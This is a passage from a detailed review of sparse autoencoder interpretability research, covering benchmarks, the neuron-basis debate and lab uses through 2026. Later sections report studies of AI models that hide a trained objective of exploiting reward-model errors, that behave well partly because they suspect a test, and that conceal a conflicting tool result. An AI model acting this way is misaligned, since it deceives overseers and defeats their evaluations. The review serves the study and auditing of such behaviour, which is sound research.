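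The SAEs did have one interesting success. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A panel of three language models judged that about a quarter of the labels in a sample were wrong. The latent was more accurate on these mislabelled sentences than a linear probe, because the probe had learned from the faulty labels and the SAE had never seen them. But the probe's disagreements with the labels also pointed to the errors, so researchers could have found them without an SAE.

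Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, from the L1 version of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, a period that includes the labs' competition in 2024. Reconstruction improved over that period, but newer designs did only slightly better as probes, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Smith and colleagues also mention a similar result from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. Apollo found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

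### AxBench and the replies to it

Steering is a more favourable test for SAEs, because Anthropic's best evidence came from it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large Stanford benchmark, compared ways of making a model talk about a given concept. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, which seems to favour SAEs, since every concept was supposed to have a latent already.

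A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the training examples, and the rival methods got 144 of them per concept. A language model also graded the steered responses from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. If these grades are *p*, *q* and *r*, the overall score is

3 / (1/p + 1/q + 1/r)

or zero if any grade is zero. A response that is fluent and relevant but never mentions the concept therefore scores nothing, as does one that repeats the concept endlessly. The table gives averages over the four layers for some of the methods.

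| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

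The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that more than 80% of the SAE-steered responses got a zero on at least one of the three grades. Prompting did far better. It is hard to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but it is also the method most people would use.

Difference in means had lost to SAEs in most of Templeton and colleagues' seven cases, where it had only one or two examples of each kind. With 72 of each, it did better than SAEs, as they had warned it might, but the advantage was modest, and it won only 59% of the direct comparisons. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, so the steering results don't show that simple methods beat SAEs in general.

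The detection scores also depended heavily on the label. The AUC was 0.695 when Wu and colleagues used the latent whose published label matched the concept, and 0.917 when they used the examples to choose the best latent. Many latents that could detect these concepts were in the dictionary with a different label. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the detection task was fairly easy.

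Critics of AxBench mostly argue that it used the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, point out that a latent can respond to a concept without making the model talk about it. They amplify each latent on a neutral prompt and check whether the words associated with its direction become more likely. Discarding latents that fail this test brought the SAE score on AxBench to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with the 0.191 Wu and colleagues reported. LoRA scored 0.602.

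The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. SAEs already scored 0.293 in this study before filtering, so the filter raised the score by a factor of about 1.9. At layer 31, it raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed, whereas LoRA's covers all 500. A user who needs a particular concept can't discard it just because its latent steers badly.

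In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They relabelled Gemma Scope latents using the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. For several of the sites, SAE steering then scored about the same as LoRA had in AxBench, but it still scored below prompting.

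Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the grader sometimes gave a zero for the concept when a response clearly included it, so some AxBench scores may be too low. But their comparison has the same imbalance as Arad and colleagues' comparison, since the LoRA figure comes from a different, unfiltered list of concepts. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. When a latent steers as its label predicts, that is good evidence that the label is right.

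Other work suggests that finding good latents for steering is still difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, and uses a probe's direction to find better ones. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the right steering strength varies from latent to latent. The spacing of the SAE's directions predicts part of this variation, with correlations of up to about 0.55 in magnitude, but the prediction gets worse in deep layers.

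These studies make it hard to argue that SAE directions are useless for steering. They also weaken the original case for SAEs, which was that researchers could steer a model without labelled data. Much of the recent improvement comes from using labels or probes to choose the latents.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping everything else. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To rule out lucky guesses, they tested only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the older model.

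They picked latents that fired often on text about the subject and rarely on ordinary text. Switching these latents off did nothing, so they set each one to a negative value whenever it fired. Doing this to a single latent about evolution and adaptation could change the older model's answer to a related question, with almost no effect elsewhere.

Farrell and colleagues compared the SAE method with RMU, which retrains some of the model's weights to scramble its activations on dangerous text. On Gemma 2 2B, both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method harmed answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but appeared to harm the prediction of ordinary text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either SAEs or how they were used would have to change a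 great deal.

As a control, they kept the original latents as the trigger for intervening but pushed the activations along the directions of other, randomly chosen latents. This worked much less well on Gemma 2 2B, so the directions mattered there. On the older model it worked about as well as the original intervention, so the SAE may have served mainly as a detector that triggered a disruption. Later papers on the idea include *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

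### Tasks that suit SAEs better

SAEs beat baselines most clearly on a narrow coding problem. In December 2024, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues published the case study *Sieve* with the company Tilde Research. They wanted to stop Llama 3.1 8B from using regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) when it wrote code. Suppressing the relevant latents worked better than the alternatives they tried when there were few labelled examples. Training the SAEs took only about nine hours on one A100, a standard AI chip.

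Smith and colleagues considered the task somewhat contrived and the concept so simple that an SAE would easily capture it. A short program could also detect regular expressions in the output and make the model try again, although this would take extra computing time. The result is still a success, and it suggests that SAEs do best when good examples are scarce and a single latent happens to match the concept.

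Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues that recent evaluations may underrate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data that resemble the training data. This is a fair complaint about some benchmarks, but it applies less well to Kantamneni and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted their labels, or to DeepMind's study, whose main test used prompts unlike its training data.

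Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger defence in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts, as in probing, steering and unlearning, where someone has to name the concept before starting and can then collect examples of it. They argue that SAEs are for cases where nobody knows what to look for. For example, a hospital might want to know which patterns in its medical notes predict a patient's outcome, or a company might want to know what biases its model's answers.

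The negative studies partly support this view. The question-mark, academic-formatting and CoLA latents all drew researchers' attention to something they hadn't thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues could reproduce such discoveries by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages that activated it most. But they noted that a single probe shows only the most important pattern, while an SAE probe can show several because it consists of separate latents.

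Discovery is harder to score than detection because there is no list of what the researchers should have found. Without a fair comparison, such as with a language model that reads the same data and proposes its own explanations, a few striking finds could make SAEs look better than they are, as hand-picked latents did in 2024. Peng and colleagues identify discovery as a type of task where SAEs' losses to simpler methods are weak evidence against them, but SAEs still have to outperform other methods at it.

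### What DeepMind gave up and what it kept

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening" but said these results alone wouldn't have made them change course. They were also influenced by the parallel studies of probing, steering and unlearning, and by how few successes SAEs had against proper baselines. The team argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

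The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term. It no longer expected that a little more work would make models easy to interpret, and it was equally doubtful about close relatives of SAEs that use the same kind of dictionary. It also guessed that the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs. The team turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models built to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

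They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating strange behaviour and faulty data sets. They didn't say SAEs were useless or that others should stop working on them. They recommended that future work focus on known faults, such as absorption, rather than on further small gains in reconstruction, and cited the Matryoshka SAE as a hopeful sign. They were also interested in SAEs that need less compute, and said they might return to SAE research if someone made real progress on its main problems.

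None of this contradicts what DeepMind had reported in 2024. Smith and colleagues still thought that SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce. The labs had agreed that latents were readable and that SAEs could be scaled up, and the 2025 results left both findings in place. But the labs no longer shared the expectation that readable latents would soon become useful.

### Were the negative results independent?

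The negative results need the same examination as the positive ones, because DeepMind's decision depended on several of them agreeing. These results overlap considerably in people, models and SAEs.

| Study | Task | SAEs | Links to DeepMind's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | Gemma Scope, with and without fine-tuning | |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 detection tasks | Mainly Gemma Scope; also TopK SAEs for Llama | Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both |
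| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | Gemma Scope and their own | Arthur Conmy co-wrote both |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering and detection | Gemma Scope | No shared authors; they thank Nanda for advice on choosing latents |

Smith and colleagues described these studies as parallel work, but two of the three studies shared authors with their own post. Nanda was the senior author of the 113-task study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Rajamanoharan advised on it. That study and the one on unlearning also came out of MATS, the mentoring programme that had supported the outside SAE team in 2023. The DeepMind post and the 113-task study are best counted as two closely related tests rather than as separate results from two groups.

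The technical overlap matters more. Both of those studies looked at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, as did one of the four parts of AxBench. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the layer because the baselines worked best there, which may have slightly favored them. A weakness in Gemma Scope could also have contributed to every defeat in the table. Its training data, for example, lacked real conversations, and fixing this made a noticeable difference in DeepMind's test.

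Other evidence suggests that Gemma Scope alone doesn't explain the poor results. Probing results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B, using another team's SAEs with a different design, and none of the eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues compared was clearly better than the rest. Farrell and colleagues had trained some of their own SAEs. Apollo Research reached the same conclusion about deception, and the Stanford team had no authors in common with DeepMind.

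The negative results also avoid the worst problem with the positive ones, which is that the labs' 2024 scores came from measures on which a partly random SAE can do nearly as well. The probing studies compared predictions with labels that had nothing to do with SAEs, so neither method could gain an advantage from an assumption that latents are features. AxBench is weaker in this respect, because it relied on a language model as judge and on automatically written labels for latents.

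DeepMind's team had little to gain from SAEs losing to simpler methods, which is a further reason to take the results seriously. The team had built Gemma Scope, predicted that SAEs would generalise better, and given them extra chances through fine-tuning. Shared authorship is less worrying here because the team reported the opposite of what it expected.

There is therefore strong evidence that, in early 2025, SAE probes were no better than good linear probes at detecting concepts someone could label. The evidence against SAEs is weaker for steering, where later studies closed much of the performance gap by choosing different latents from the same SAEs. For unlearning, it rests largely on one study of two small models. All these comparisons also rest on the assumption that the right way to test an SAE is with a concept chosen in advance, so more of them would provide little evidence about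 how well SAEs discover concepts nobody had specified.

The linear probe used a single direction to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, although a probe can find a direction that the model itself never uses. SAEs assume sparsity as well as linear representation, and no single latent in DeepMind's SAEs separated the requests as well as the probe did.

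## Whether the assumption behind all three programmes was right

All three labs turned to SAEs because they thought superposition made neurons the wrong unit to study. Templeton and colleagues were open about this assumption, calling dictionary learning the natural approach "if one believes these hypotheses". Because all three labs started from the same premise, the agreement between their results can't test it.

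In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had first argued for the premise, turned against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons in modern models make sense as they are, and that the field had misread its classic evidence.

### The original evidence

The case for the assumption began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Cammarata, Olah and their co-authors described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. They also described a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in neurons with spare capacity, so that later neurons could recover it. *Toy Models of Superposition* then showed that a tiny network will store rare features together in this way.

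Language models looked even worse. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and Cammarata recalls that the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. On the most generous measure, OpenAI's 2023 project could explain about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons, or roughly 5,200 of 307,200. (The figure of one in three hundred comes from a stricter cut-off.)

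All this shows that neurons were hard to read, which superposition would explain. But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists three other ways a neuron can end up with mixed meanings. The simplest is that the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a model with two neurons represents "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but the two features fit in two dimensions without interfering. Rotating the coordinates would separate them without an oversized dictionary. The other two possibilities are that the model represents features non-linearly, or that it builds up its representations without a fixed list of features.

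A commenter on the essay added a fourth, that a neuron may track a single concept the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics, for example, might not recognise a unit that estimates entropy.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the supposed advantage of SAEs in tracing circuits came partly from comparing latents with the wrong baseline. The supposed advantage was that a few latents could explain what would otherwise take many neurons.

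A language model's neurons sit in a part of each layer called the MLP. The MLP computes how active each neuron is, multiplies each activity by a fixed direction, and adds the sum of the results to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies compared latents with the coordinates of that sum, which have no special meaning, instead of with the neurons. OpenAI's comparisons with raw channels of the residual stream have a similar weakness.

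Arora and colleagues used sentences that Llama 3.1 8B had to continue with the right form of a verb, such as "The parents" followed by "are" and not "is". They estimated how much each unit contributed to the choice, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and replaced the activity of all the others with its average. If *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

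where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4.8 and the averaged model by 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. A second measure, completeness, tests whether the preference disappears when only the circuit is averaged out.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They were somewhat larger than circuits made of latents until the team switched to a better way of estimating each unit's contribution, after which about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Tests on two Gemma 2 models, using DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, gave broadly similar results. In a harder task, the model had to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and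 the team could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

Choosing between "is" and "are" is a simple task, and a neuron that helps with it could still do unrelated things elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that neurons have single meanings. But it does remove one practical argument for SAEs, because neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

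Cammarata goes further and denies that superposition explains the classic cases. Cammarata re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These other examples matter because almost any two things have something in common, so a description that covers only cats and cars would prove little. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

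Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from the combination of dog neurons that carries it. *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image model that contains the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after retraining with the same size and data and the kind of architectural improvements that later models use. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had many neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network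 had several. This tests superposition much more directly than a list of confusing neurons does, though only in image models, and a researcher who had a view on the answer judged which neurons were interpretable.

To explain the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related meanings during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another example, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay, is a neuron that fired on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and Bengali text, which turned out to involve "pr" once decoded or translated. The meanings are related in both cases, whereas superposition groups features only because they rarely occur together.

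### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and each end of a neuron's activity is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

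Press reports set the 90% beside the 1.7% from 2023, but the two figures measure different things.

| Estimate | Model | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A written explanation predicts the neuron's activity well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, reported by Hindustan Times | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | One pole of the neuron has one main job | About 90% |

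The middle row is the closest to a fair comparison, because the model is the same. The sample of 500 neurons is large enough that chance could shift the result by only about 4 percentage points either way. But the standard has changed along with the tools. In 2023 an explanation had to predict a neuron's activity on each token, and a neuron can have one main meaning even if its explanation fails that test.

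Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the last figure look better. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and for some of those neurons the two jobs are unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on the threshold. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its range of meanings grows as researchers count weaker activity. A tool that looks only at the preceding text could also miss that the neuron sometimes detects that the next word will be "boat". In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active. OpenAI's SAE team had warned in 2024 that strong activations can make a unit look cleaner than it is, and the warning applies equally to neurons.

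### What other researchers made of it

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that much of the enthusiasm came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's SAE paper, thought the work was merely fine. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had also been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

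Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The central dispute is over this definition, because Cammarata sees "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job with an offshoot, while under a stricter definition they are two meanings. Cammarata, quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, considers single meanings "almost the wrong question" and would ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

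Nanda's other objection, which would hold even if the numbers were right, is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a dangerous plan only in combination with a neuron for socks.

Two sets of results in November made the argument easier to test. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages on which a neuron fires from random text. Even a description as broad as "fires on 'stop'"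 can pass that kind of test. In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The second set came from Anthropic's own fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" on prompts about who wrote a certain Gospel and on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron fires on unrelated inputs but does one thing when judged by its output. This raises Nanda's question about definitions again, since it isn't obvious that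 two Johns are one concept.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such classifiers had also beaten SAE latents at DeepMind.

These studies are more varied than the 2024 SAE papers. Researchers at Transluce and Stanford traced circuits, Goodfire's team wrote and tested descriptions, and the Anthropic fellows examined outputs. The essay and its companion share an author and an employer, so they count as roughly one source. Together the studies are good evidence that neurons in current language models are far more usable than the field believed in 2023. They are weaker evidence that unrelated concepts never share a neuron, because most of them focus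 on strong activations or a neuron's main effect.

### Curves instead of directions

Another challenge is to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each concept has its own direction. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) collects evidence that models arrange many concepts along curves. For example, language models represent days of the week and months as loops, and years as a smooth curve.

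A single direction represents a loop poorly. If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle, January could be at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). April and October then have the same value along the direction from July to January, so that value doesn't distinguish them. Steering in a straight line from January to July also passes through (0, 0), which isn't a month.

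Goodfire shows the practical effect in a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The model represents the car's positions as points along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. Like the toy models of 2022, this example shows what can happen in a network small enough to inspect, but the loops and curves in language models suggest that the effect isn't limited to small networks.

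An SAE can still reconstruct a curve by covering it with many latents, but what the curve represents may not be clear from their labels. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The 23 latents listed for it have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and the names of parties in legal opinions, and none mentions rhyme. Curves may also partly explain why separately trained SAEs disagree, since two SAEs could divide the same curve at different points and reconstruct it equally well.

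Goodfire still calls linear models of representation surprisingly powerful and SAEs valuable for breaking a model down without labels. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need several tools. Neurons may be good enough inside the MLPs, while the residual stream may need a method that looks for features that each span a few dimensions.

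### What this would mean for the 2024 results

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition in the residual stream, and may make it more likely. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* estimates that the layers before the middle of a 50-layer model have about a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream. If more than one in a hundred of these neurons contributes a concept of its own, and later layers don't erase most of those concepts, the stream has to hold more concepts than it has dimensions. So the neuron findings don't remove the reason for using SAEs on the stream, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI with GPT-4.

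Anthropic's 2023 paper is more open to criticism because it decomposed a layer of neurons. But the neurons it studied may have been harder to interpret than those of a large modern model, as the lower figure for GPT-2 XL suggests.

The labs' comparisons with neurons would also need repeating. Latents from Claude 3 Sonnet scored higher on readability than its neurons, but a 2024 language model wrote the explanations. Better tools might close the gap, or they might raise both scores. To find out, researchers would have to run the same tools on neurons and latents from one model.

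If curved representations are common, the problem is more general, because all three labs looked for directions. A latent's label could then accurately describe the text that activates it but miss the concept the latent belongs to. The number of latents for San Francisco would measure how finely an SAE had divided a region, but would be weak evidence of how many concepts the model has there.

If either challenge were correct, the labs' observations would still hold. SAEs would scale, and many latents would be readable and would steer a model as expected from their labels. But the labs would lose their main reason for expecting latents to be a model's own units, because that expectation came from the two hypotheses, not from their measurements.

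## What the labs did with sparse autoencoders after 2025 began

All three labs kept using SAEs after DeepMind decided in March 2025 to put less work into them. Anthropic used them to examine new models before release, OpenAI used them to study why narrow training can make a model broadly malicious, and DeepMind published a second collection of SAEs.

Continued use of SAEs is weak evidence that their latents match a model's features. A lab may keep an SAE because it takes little compute to run once trained and sometimes turns up something unexpected, and a rough match is enough for that. A lab may also drop a tool that works because its researchers see something better to do. A particular use is more informative if the researchers also tried a simpler method or confirmed the finding without using an SAE.

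### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other researchers who didn't know the objective tried to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal as one task for which SAEs have proved useful.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act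 on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to find the common cause of this behavior, which was that the model knew about these scoring errors and exploited them.

Anthropic later gave the same job to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own training data, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE was working as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. If so, ordinary search is the simpler baseline, and it did very well in their experiments. Agents with access to only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately.

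Such documents may not exist for a real model, so it is more useful to test whether an auditor's tool can reveal the objective from the model's activations alone.

### Sentences in place of latents

Anthropic's newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), also rebuilds activations, but it passes them through a written description instead of a list of latents. One copy of the language model reads an activation *h* and writes a text *z*. A second copy reads the text and produces a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training makes

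loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible, with an extra penalty that helps to keep the text readable. The researchers first teach both copies with summaries written by another Claude model, because without this step some runs produced garbled text that still gave good reconstructions. After full training, the NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared SAEs with other tools in the auditing game and found that SAEs "do not reliably improve win rates in any configuration". They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on the same layer, using only general text. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with no access to the training data found the objective 12–15% of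 the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

The comparison somewhat favored the NLA. It started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study, while the SAE had to learn everything from general text. This advantage is fair in a test of usefulness, because an auditor could start an NLA the same way in practice, but it makes the result weaker evidence about whether the concept was there for an SAE to find. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model produced no mention of reward models. The NLA was the better tool, but it still failed in at least 85% of audits.

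NLAs have faults that give Anthropic reasons to keep SAEs. They invent details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text, and generate about 500 tokens for each activation they explain. That is far too slow for monitoring every token while a model trains, but an SAE or a linear probe might be fast enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use SAEs to check NLAs, and find that SAE latents generally support the written explanations, though the explanations are often more specific.

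### Tracing circuits

Anthropic's circuit tracing uses relatives of SAEs called transcoders. A transcoder also has sparse latents, but it is trained to predict the output of a layer's MLP from its input, so it can replace part of the model's computation. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributed to others and to the final answer. They can also build these graphs from SAE latents.

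One result from this work has since held up when tested with a different method. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model's activations already represent "rabbit" as a candidate rhyme before it begins the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for the same planning in Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. Opus then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In Haiku 3.5, swapping in the edited activation at the layer where Lindsey's team had located the plan consistently produced "mouse".

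Lindsey co-wrote both studies, and both tools come from the same lab and were trained by reconstruction. But an NLA doesn't assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions, so an error in that assumption is unlikely to explain both results. The agreement is good evidence that the model plans the rhyme, but much weaker evidence that the latents in the original graph were the units in which the model stored its plan.

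The two methods also gave consistent results on an arithmetic problem. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool to solve a problem whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph then showed that latents for "ends in 91", active on the original problem, outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

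### Checking models before release

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. For Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers used SAEs to investigate whether the model was behaving well because it suspected it was being tested. They had put it in 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave. It never did, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

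They chose 14 directions that might represent this suspicion and steered the model away from each in turn. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were simple contrasts. One was the model's activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

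Steering away from any of the 14 latents made the model mention tests less often. Steering away from some of them also made it begin to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Steering with ten randomly chosen latents had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the result.

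This is one of the better-designed uses of SAEs at any lab, because the four contrasts served as both a simpler baseline and a check using a different method. A third method, which used no internal directions, gave a consistent result. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5's predictions and Sonnet 4's, the model voiced its suspicion more often. The finding that suspicion had grown, and that it partly restrained the model, therefore doesn't depend on SAEs.

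Whether SAEs added anything is less clear. DeepMind's team writes that SAEs "did not beat steering" with simple contrasts. The summary in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) goes further and describes simple steering as more effective than complex methods. Anthropic reports a more even result from its longer simulated audits, where an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content and a contrast between fictional and real both stood out for causing several kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers scaled the two kinds of direction differently, so the comparison can't show which is better.

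Equal performance is still disappointing for the SAE, because making one takes far more work than writing two sentences. Its possible advantage is that nobody has to write the sentences. Anthropic's team found four of the latents by looking for those that had become more active on such tests during training, without first deciding what they should represent. In this case, though, the model was already writing that it suspected a test, so the researchers knew what to look for.

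The team also tested whether the four latents' activity predicted misbehaviour without steering. Across 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, it did so only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic still used SAEs to check its models in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) as practical tools. Anthropic also used an SAE to examine Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card is dated April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of those methods, lists latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The 2024 warning that a model may represent lying without lying also applies to guilt.

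### OpenAI's personas

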